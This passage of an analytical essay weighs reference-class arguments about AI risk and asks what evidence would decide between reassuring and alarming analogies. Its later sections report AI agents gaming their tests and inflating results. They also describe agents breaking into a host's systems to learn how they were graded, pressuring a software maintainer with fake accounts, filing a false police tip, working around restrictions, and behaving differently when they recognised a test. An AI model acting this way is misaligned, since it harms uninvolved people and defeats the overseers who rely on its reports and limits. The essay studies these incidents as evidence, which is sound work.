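Hanson also had a more constructive reply in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), which describes every comparison as a choice of abstraction, meaning that we ignore some details to concentrate on others. Which details matter depends on the purpose. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, its length and conductivity to see that nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm, and its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A hammer may therefore be quite like a mask for an interior decorator and nothing like one for a carpenter.

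Hanson chose abstractions from the economics of growth to analyze the creation of machine minds. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word has already nearly finished the argument. He then took up Hanson's claim that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has very little volume but would be extremely annoying to pack. We know that shape matters too because we can picture trying to close the lid. Yudkowsky concluded that choosing a class already requires some reasoning about causes.

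Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the abstractions of growth economics over several decades. In 2010 he suggested comparing rival abstractions by their "reliability, ambiguity, and track records", and asked what track record there was for Yudkowsky's preferred terms, "intelligence" and "self-improving".

This gives people a way to choose between reference classes without appealing to taste, but a good record for one purpose may not count for another. Economists have often used their theories of growth to study countries and industries, but never to study a machine that redesigns itself. The record Hanson relies on is valuable here only if such a machine behaves like a growing economy. Yudkowsky's terms had no advantage, since hardly anyone had made successful forecasts with them.

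In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Hanson also warned that anyone can dismiss a comparison as superficial and promise that detailed reasoning will do better, although most detailed reasoning doesn't. He wanted people to collect old disputes, note what each style of argument had predicted, and check who turned out to be right. That would be more useful than exchanging more examples, even though, as he admitted, it is an outside view about outside views.

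### The three marks of tennis

Yudkowsky gave a definition in 2012, during an argument about "tool AI". Karnofsky had suggested that people might build advanced AI as a tool that gives advice, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Yudkowsky thought this put AI in a convenient class of advice-giving software, and listed three marks of reference-class tennis:

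1. There are many possible classes, and everyone has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.
3. The person citing the class does so in a way that tries to end the discussion.

His early example was an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates observes that greater things come from smaller ones, and that waking and sleep come from each other. He concludes that since life and death are also opposites, the living must come from the dead, and the souls of the dead must exist somewhere in the meantime. His other examples have little in common with dying except the word "opposite".

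One reader complained that Yudkowsky had defined reference-class tennis so that its players were always wrong. Correct use of a class wouldn't count as tennis, so the word could only be an insult. The same reader joked that Yudkowsky had a favourite class of his own, things that people understand best by discussing the details and ignoring similar past cases, and that putting AI in it let him serve an ace while pretending not to play. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

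The complaint about the definition is mostly fair. The second and third marks describe faults, so anyone who shows both is already in the wrong. But each mark is useful on its own. When someone asked Yudkowsky how the marks applied to Karnofsky, he said the first was obviously present, the second was open to dispute, and there were only small and forgivable traces of the third. This answer is more helpful than "tennis" because Karnofsky could accept the first mark and contest the second.

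### An older problem in philosophy

Philosophers noticed long ago that one case can belong to many classes. The English logician John Venn, who wrote *The Logic of Chance* (1866), gave an example with invented figures. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). The two figures don't even narrow down the chance that Madeira would help an Englishman with consumption. If English consumptives are a small enough part of both groups, Madeira could help all of them or harm all of them.

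The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. In Venn's example, that means looking for records of consumptive English people in Madeira. A reader of taw's post similarly suggested taking the overlap of the competing classes. This often works well. For example, a life insurer who knows someone's age, sex and smoking habits should use all three.

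Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle the AI dispute, because the narrowest relevant class is empty. No past AI system was more capable than people at almost everything, so to find any cases we have to drop part of that description. Dropping "more capable than people" leaves ordinary software and other inventions, which people have controlled. Dropping "AI system" instead leaves species and empires, which often did as they liked with weaker neighbours. We can't use the rule to choose between these two classes, because neither lies inside the other.

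Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a better theory of probability won't remove the difficulty. Philosophers had mostly treated the problem as a fault in theories that define probability as a frequency, but Hájek finds versions of it in the main rival theories too, at least in those informative enough to guide reasoning. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. There is a probability that Madeira will harm a man given that he is English, and another given that he has consumption, and the two don't contradict each other. But Hájek accepts that the traveller still has to decide which one to act on.

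The difficulty shrinks when people make many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025). Suppose two hospital computer models disagree about the risks of 10,000 patients. The hospital can wait a year, see which model was more accurate, and correct the worse one. But the paper adds that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case. Losing control of advanced AI would be an individual case, and a society that waited to see which forecast was more accurate might be unable to act on what it learned.

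### The argument that nothing can decide

With this background, we can state the sceptic's argument in full:

1. AI belongs to many classes of past cases, and these support different forecasts.
2. No fact about the world favours one class over another.
3. The two sides disagree about the same question, and only because they chose different classes.
4. Therefore, no evidence can settle the dispute.

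Premise 1 is true. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to collect reference classes for a catastrophe caused by AI with superhuman general abilities, and knew of no earlier attempt. Freitas-Groff attributed this largely to such AI being "in a real sense unprecedented", and described the material as reference classes "or at least analogies".

Premise 2 is false, because there are at least two ways to compare classes. One is to check whether the cause of the old result is present in the new case. The forty-year delay with electricity depended on expensive power and on buildings designed around steam engines, and we can find out whether offices face anything similar with AI. The same check rules out the class of predictions by people whose names end in N, since nobody can say how a surname would affect a forecast.

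The other way is to compare how uniform the classes are. The student's dozen assignments, each finished the day before it was due, form a very uniform class. General-purpose technologies vary much more. Steam power did most for British productivity after 1850, about eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Electricity took about forty years to raise factory productivity. Computers took about twenty-five years counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, or about fifty counting from the first electronic computers in the 1940s. Each delay lasted decades, which supports predicting a delay for AI too, but the delays vary far too much to predict how long it will be.

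The class of animals that live alongside people is even less uniform if the forecast is about survival. The dodo is extinct and gorillas are critically endangered, but there are more than twenty billion chickens, and rats thrive in cities where people have tried for centuries to get rid of them. The class is more uniform if the forecast is about influence, since none of these animals has any say in human plans. So the gorilla comparison is a poor basis for forecasting human extinction and a somewhat better one for forecasting that humans will lose control.

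Premise 3 fails too, partly because the two sides are often answering different questions. An economist who cites electricity to predict slow growth and a safety researcher who cites evolution to predict that AI will have unwanted aims could both be right.

Even on the shared question of human control, the main writers don't rely only on reference classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk based on past cases because they see no suitable reference class. Yudkowsky argued in 2005 that there was none for the arrival of AI. Both sides therefore argue about causes, such as whether limits on an AI system's power would hold and whether training produces unwanted aims.

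One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can put a number on the risk, then nobody can be confident that policies to reduce it are unnecessary or would make it worse. That seems right. The lack of a reference class counts against anyone who claims to know how large the risk is, including someone who claims that it is negligible.

The sceptic is still right that before we can check a cause, we have to decide which features of AI are worth checking. People on both sides know that companies build AI systems and that some of these systems can make plans. They disagree about which fact will matter more once the systems are much more capable, and no list of past cases can settle that. In the joint example, this was the disagreement about how likely advanced AI is to be a goal-directed agent. Past cases can't settle the argument about control, but other evidence might, because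 people can investigate whether AI systems have a particular feature in a way that they can't investigate whether AI "is like" a gorilla.

### A scale instead of a boundary

In a 2024 comment on Barnett's essay against AI analogies, Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, put analogies and reference classes on a single scale, according to how hard it is to counter them with a rival. At one end is the student with a dozen past assignments, where it is difficult to think of a serious rival class. At the other is Socrates's argument about life and death. Kokotajlo advised treating analogies as low-grade evidence, weaker than proper reference classes or explicit models. It is fair to answer one analogy with another, but people should do so briefly and then discuss how each resembles AI.

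He also said that a class is good insofar as it is uncontroversial, but an uncontroversial class can still be a bad guide. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many American lenders assumed that national house prices hardly ever fell, because they had hardly ever fallen since the Second World War. Few people objected to this class, even though it left out the Depression, and it predicted badly what came next. A controversial class isn't necessarily bad either, since a determined opponent can invent a rival to any class. A better measure is the quality of the best rival class. For the student's assignments, there is hardly any rival. For human control of AI, each side has a rival that the other can't easily dismiss, so the comparisons belong near the analogy end.

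Kokotajlo had made a related complaint in 2021, when he urged people to stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included the same well-known forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. The danger is that people will trust the other methods because of experiments that tested only one. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI won't take over" may have studied 200 cases or may just find the idea weird.

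Yudkowsky replied gloomily that people would carry on as before and call it "reference class forecasting" instead. Another commenter hadn't found "the outside view" confusing in conversation, since speakers usually made clear what they were extrapolating from, and thought most intellectuals still paid too little attention to past cases. This commenter would have been content if people said "an outside view" instead. That change would help in the AI dispute by reminding listeners that there are other outside views.

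### How the marks apply to AI

**There are many reference classes, and each side has a favourite.** This is clearly true of the analogies for AI. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the research institute LawAI, describes a "dazzling range" of analogies, metaphors and comparisons. People who expect AI to be manageable favour general-purpose technologies, and people who fear it favour more capable agents. But this alone is weak evidence that the dispute is only reference-class tennis, since doctors also disagree about which group of patients to compare someone with, and some of them are right.

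One sign of reference-class tennis is that the new case differs from every member of the class more than the members differ from one another. Whether the reassuring analogies show this sign depends on the claim. For the pace of economic change, they mostly don't, because steam, electricity and computers already differ enormously from one another and AI may not fall far outside their range. For human control, they do, because the ability to plan matters most there and none of those earlier machines had it.

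The alarming analogies to natural selection, gorillas and space probes have so little in common that AI could hardly differ more from them than they do from one another. A set can pass this test just because its members are unrelated. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2012 when he questioned whether the members of such classes form a natural category. These three don't, so people should treat them as illustrations of separate causes. The class of more capable species is more coherent, but AI differs from its members in ways they don't differ from one another, because they all evolved and no weaker species designed, trained or tested a stronger one.

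One sign of reference-class tennis is **an attempt to end the discussion** with an analogy. The most careful writers on both sides largely avoid this. Narayanan and Kapoor spend far more pages on limits to diffusion and methods of control than on the analogy to electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and engineering to introduce claims about how AI training works, although a critic could fairly ask why Yudkowsky, who objects to reference-class tennis, co-wrote a book with so many analogies. The sign is much clearer in short versions of the arguments, such as "People always panic about new technology" and "nobody controls a smarter species", which both sound as if they are meant to settle the question.

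Refusing every comparison can end a discussion just as abruptly. If someone says that superintelligence is unlike any past case and that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, no record of past obstacles could count against them. Refusing to use a reference class is reasonable only if the person then describes a mechanism that others can examine.

The dispute is therefore partly reference-class tennis. The two sides can compare causes and records when they disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. When they disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI, trading past cases is just tennis if they stop there, but the better arguments go further.

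### How to stop playing

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to let an AI system run its water pumps. One councillor says that AI is like electricity, which every city adopted and none regrets. Another says that it is like a new species. The first brings up calculators, and the second brings up the Aztecs. Several signs suggest that they have started to play tennis:

- Each new case comes straight after an objection to the last one, and nobody answers the objection.
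- Neither councillor has said which similarity matters.
- The name of the class already contains the verdict, as "panic" and "takeover" do.
- Neither would change their forecast if their example turned out to be historically false.

Any of them can stop the game by asking both speakers to name the feature that makes their class relevant and say what would show that AI lacks it. The first councillor might say that electricity is relevant because engineers can always override it. That argument would be weaker if, during a trial, the engineers told the system to stop filling a reservoir and it carried on by opening a different valve. The second might say that a species is relevant because it pursues its own ends when others try to stop it. That argument would be weaker if the system stopped whenever the engineers told it to, even when stopping meant missing its target and it had no sign that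 anyone was testing it.

The two councillors started from different analogies, electricity and the Aztecs, but now propose almost the same trial. They may still disagree about how far its result would apply to a more capable system, in which case each can say which change in the system would make the result unreliable. A councillor who can't name any result that would count against their analogy should stop using it as evidence.

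## Look for evidence about AI that separates the two sets

The trial of the water pumps would be worth running because the two councillors expect different results. If both expected the system to stop when the engineers told it to, watching it stop wouldn't show which of them was right. Similarly, news about AI helps to decide between the two sets of analogies only if it is more likely under one set than the other.

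Suppose someone considers the alarming and reassuring views equally likely when a new model breaks a record. If the record was 95 per cent likely under the alarming view and 90 per cent likely under the reassuring one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Their confidence in the alarming view should rise from 50 to about 51 per cent, however impressive the record is. An observation that was 80 per cent likely under one view and 20 per cent likely under the other would raise their confidence in the first view from 50 to 80 per cent.

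The rule also applies when something doesn't happen. Suppose the chance that next year an AI system outside a laboratory will seriously resist being shut down is 30 per cent if the alarming view is right and 3 per cent if the reassuring view is right. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely would then give the alarming view a 91 per cent chance of being right if this happens, and about 42 per cent if it doesn't. Anyone who would treat the event as strong evidence for the alarming view therefore has to treat a year without it as mild evidence against that view.

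Both sides should choose their probabilities before they see the result, because afterwards almost anyone can explain why they expected it. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), members of CRUX, a Princeton project that tests AI agents, logged their predictions before the test runs.

A vague prediction is also hard to test, because if it fits nearly any outcome, no outcome can do much to refute or support it. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor called the core of their thesis "a very weak claim" and said many readers find it almost tautological, so their more specific predictions are better tests.

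### Benchmarks and real work

Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't separate the two sets. People who fear AI expect it, but it also fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to affect society slowly even if its methods improve as fast as anyone can imagine. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, and that this showed remarkably little about whether it could practise law. A long stall in benchmark progress would be more informative, because it would count against the alarming view but not the reassuring one.

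Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried a more realistic test. They gave models the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

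AI success rates on freelance work have risen similarly, from a lower level. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete whole online projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026.

These tests are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation, the stage at which a method becomes a dependable product. They described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, and that barrier is shrinking quickly. But they never said how long it would last, and they expect adoption and diffusion to take time even after it is gone. The results make the slow view a little less likely but don't contradict it.

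Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, separates the views better. Narayanan and Kapoor say its technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. If capability led directly to social change, someone who foresaw the capabilities should have predicted the social effects better. This is only one forecaster, but Kokotajlo made the predictions in advance and had no reason to help the other side.

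### Whether AI is spreading fast

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed the view that AI spreads slowly. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast it spreads. Much of their evidence came from about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

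Alexander thinks such software is a poor guide to chatbots. A hospital that wants a tool for predicting sepsis has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types in the treatment plan. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. He thinks this happened because AI is general enough, and similar enough to a person, that people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

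Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a product's release doesn't amount to diffusion, because people still have to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of that share, or 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Alexander's figure for doctors has the same weakness, because it counts a doctor who asked one question in a year.

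Figures from OpenAI illustrate both arguments. In August 2025 Altman said that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had used its reasoning models on a given day, although such models had been available for months. After GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, the share rose to 7 per cent within days. People had been slow to adopt a better product, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, until OpenAI let them use it without changing their habits.

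Use has grown since the 2024 survey. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran it, reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that American workers spent 5.7 per cent of their work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1 per cent in November 2024. They estimated that the technology might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

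Firms give a more modest account. *Firm Data on AI*, published by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues in February 2026, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. This forecast is less useful than the findings about the past, because the survey predates the much more capable agents of autumn 2026.

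These figures all bear on claim 1, that AI's effects on the economy will take decades. They give the electricity analogy mixed support. Electric motors took eighteen years after the first central power stations to reach about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, while generative AI passed 5 per cent of work hours in under three years. The measures differ, but early adoption looks much faster this time. But the gap between use and measured productivity looks much the same as it did with electricity.

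The productivity figures distinguish fast diffusion from slow diffusion better than they distinguish the two camps. In their joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI 2027* authors also expected fairly gradual diffusion before strong AGI, so a modest effect by 2026 shouldn't surprise either camp. Measured productivity would become a much better test if strong AGI arrived and the figures still hardly moved.

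Alexander also objects to measuring AI use in hours. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could settle a national tariff policy in one session with a chatbot. His scenario depends mainly on adoption by three groups: AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the habits of insurance offices can't slow their adoption. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

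This objection is fair for claim 4. If people lose control of AI inside a laboratory or a defence ministry, the average number of hours that executives spend with a chatbot will not have been a warning sign. But the objection doesn't defend the claim that the whole economy is changing quickly, because that would require insurance offices to be changing quickly too.

### Forecasting and persuasion

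In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people against their own interests. These predictions are valuable because events could prove them wrong. Both bear on claim 4, because a system that could foresee events and persuade people far better than its supervisors could would be much harder to control.

Their reason is that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance. If an event has a 60 per cent probability, even a perfect forecaster can only say 60 per cent. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The perfect forecaster's expected score on this event is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50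 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the lowest error that chance allows.

Alexander agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He suggests that people in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", members of the public who consistently did better than the pundits. Teams with simple software then did better still. But Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasters may not have much room to improve. So even he might not expect AI to beat human forecasters by a wide margin.

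AI systems have been catching up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, runs a test called ForecastBench, in which people and models forecast events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, while the best model had 0.101. The institute extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

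If AI only matched human forecasters, that wouldn't refute the prediction, which was that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled how much to allow for small human faults, such as slightly too extreme probabilities. They could make the prediction much more precise by naming a margin. For example, if a model beat teams of superforecasters by a fifth of their Brier score two years running, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people are near the limit.

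The persuasion results already fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less well. Many experiments ask only whether someone's opinion changed, and the person risks nothing by changing it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a test in which people could be talked into giving a £20 bonus to charity, and object that people often give to charity anyway. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer to testing the prediction. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a person or an AI model tried to influence them. When arguing for wrong answers, the model lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 8.

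The participants lost money by following the model's advice, so it did persuade them to act against their interests. But they didn't know they were doing so, the sums were small, and the human persuaders were paid for success but not trained. A stronger test would compare the model with professional salespeople or negotiators, and ask people to give up something they knew they valued. The quiz is evidence against the prediction, but it is far from showing that a system could talk a guard into opening a door.

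### AI that helps to build AI

The two sides also made different predictions about AI research. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with AI systems building better systems that build better ones in turn. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers would automate their work gradually and that the loop was unlikely to begin at a single moment.

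These predictions are closer than they sound. Alexander replied that his model contains no sudden jumps either. Change can be continuous and still very steep, like the face of Everest. The absence of an explosion by the end of 2026 is also weak evidence, because two years from the 2025 reply would be 2027. It would be more informative to know whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the work.

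In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it hadn't sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The findings accompanied Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

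In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is a much weaker form of self-improvement than a loop that runs without people.

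Both statements could be true. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 64 per cent of its former time, so researchers finish about 1.6 times as many projects. If each improvement now also takes 1.6 times as many projects to find, progress continues at the old rate, even though AI has become essential to it. The measured trend is better evidence than an executive's remark, but both come from a company with an interest in how its progress looks.

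Other companies describe a larger role for AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's model carried out a late stage of another model's training after a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about its research direction, but that full recursive self-improvement hadn't been achieved.

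In a harder outside test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

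The models also exaggerated their results. Both repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, though they had acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the figures. Human researchers therefore had to check everything, which removes some of the benefit of automating the work. An advocate who searches twenty historical cases for four that fit makes the same mistake as the models.

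Newer models' training data probably included the published method. These models scored higher but still couldn't fully match the method. The CRUX project found a similar gap when it compared agents with researchers whose work was unpublished. The agents could do the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the agents' papers.

AI does much better when someone else has defined the goal precisely. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, researchers asked models to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 set a new record. As the title indicates, it also engaged in specification gaming, which means meeting a task's wording while defeating its purpose.

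By autumn 2026, AI was doing a large share of AI research without clearly changing the pace of that research. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) takes a sceptical view of self-improvement, but both sides should have expected these results at this early stage. Owen and Bye say that progress has been "exceptionally fast" and plan to repeat the test. If the 15 per cent became 100 per cent within a year or two and the overall trend still didn't bend upwards, the idea of an explosion would be hard to defend. If the trend bent sharply upwards, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that institutions and access rights limit AI's power, but their case would then rest on those external limits alone.

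### The incidents of 2026

For claim 4, the most useful evidence is about whether advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent, since the balance between the two sets depended heavily on how probable that is. Several incidents in 2026 are relevant. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the best-known one in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded.

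The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It said that no harm resulted. It had disclosed the incident by mid-September and published a further investigation in October.

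On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its own agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In most of the cases it disclosed, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

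The systems found another route when something blocked them, which fits the definition of a goal-directed agent quite closely. The reassuring analogies gave no reason to expect this behaviour, so the incidents should raise the probability we assign to advanced AI being an agent.

One rival explanation is that the models mistook the real world for a simulation. The UK institute tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Schupbach recommends this kind of test.

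The incidents provide much less evidence about a lasting loss of control. The agents pursued tasks that people had given them, such as getting a good score, and nothing indicates that they kept a hidden aim from one task to the next. They didn't stop anyone from shutting them down. People found out what had happened and changed the arrangements, though in the Philadelphia case this took two months, which the police called unacceptable.

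In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. If they behave better because of better training, that supports claim 4. If they behave better only when they recognise a test, that supports the fear that a system could pass every test and still be dangerous. To find out which explanation is right, researchers need tests that the models can't recognise.

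Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents mainly as a security failure. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI hadn't used them adequately. They also think the incidents support their view that problems will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Many AI safety researchers instead see an alignment crisis, and expect such incidents to become more frequent and damaging as agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

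A small, visible incident is likely under both views. Thompson notes that an early period of safety chaos is normal for a new technology, and people who fear AI have long expected warning signs. The views differ more about the next few years. If companies adopt strong controls and more capable agents still escape them more often, Kapoor and Narayanan's reading will look weak. The alarmed reading will look weak if the controls keep working as the agents improve.

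In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan expected commercial pressure to reward careful companies. They cited self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and succeeded, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and dropped out. They now concede that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. These failed predictions count against claim 4 more than the agents' behaviour does, because the argument for human control depends on people using the controls.

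AI agents also take unwanted actions outside laboratories. Cross cites a Salt Security survey in which almost half of security and technology professionals reported a confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The true share is probably lower, because the figure includes suspected cases and Salt sells security products. Even so, the survey makes it harder to dismiss the incidents as products of unusual tests.

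Jerry Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity (interview in Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He wants people to concentrate on near and obvious risks, including cybersecurity and liability for faulty products. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says the comparison doesn't apply to agents.

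Kaplan is right that nothing in the incidents suggests resentment. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear harm that arises as a side effect, not from resentment. An agent that attacks a stranger's project to complete a task is a small example of such harm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) likewise objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human. Dropping the word improves the description, but it doesn't make the software easier to control.

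Archer and Suhendra (2026) object in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that a truly general intelligence would notice when a plan had become absurd and would question it. In their view, language models only extend a story that someone else has begun, so the incidents show the limits of the models' generality. This may well be correct about current models, but a system can carry out a plan without reflecting on it. If Archer and Suhendra are right, systems should take fewer ruinous actions as they become more general. This prediction is useful because people who fear capable agents expect the reverse.

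### What happened when forecasters compared their reasons

People may still disagree after seeing better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues. In spring 2023 they brought together eleven people who were sceptical about extinction-level risks from AI, most of them superforecasters, and eleven who were worried, most of them specialists in AI risk. For eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

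At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent and the worried group's was 20 per cent, still more than 150 times as high.

The sceptics and the worried participants both expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at essentially all intellectual tasks by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome involving AI within the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30 and 40 per cent. The sceptics tended to think that large changes take a long time and that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The disagreement over these points is much the same as the one between the two sets of analogies.

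The best crux they found for the near future was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to this question but don't settle it, because an AI system can get out of a test environment much more easily than it can survive outside one while people try to stop it.

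Later work suggests that we can't tell who is right about AI's dangers from who was right about its progress. In 2025 the institute checked short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across the tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term.

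So neither a sceptic's good general record nor a worried specialist's correct prediction about a benchmark proves good judgement about AI. Both need observations that bear directly on the claim in dispute, and the table suggests some for each of the four claims. The two sets conflict directly only on claim 4, so evidence against any of the first three claims weakens the reassuring set without strengthening the alarming one.

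| Claim | Would favour the reassuring set | Would count against it | Would settle little |
|---|---|---|---|
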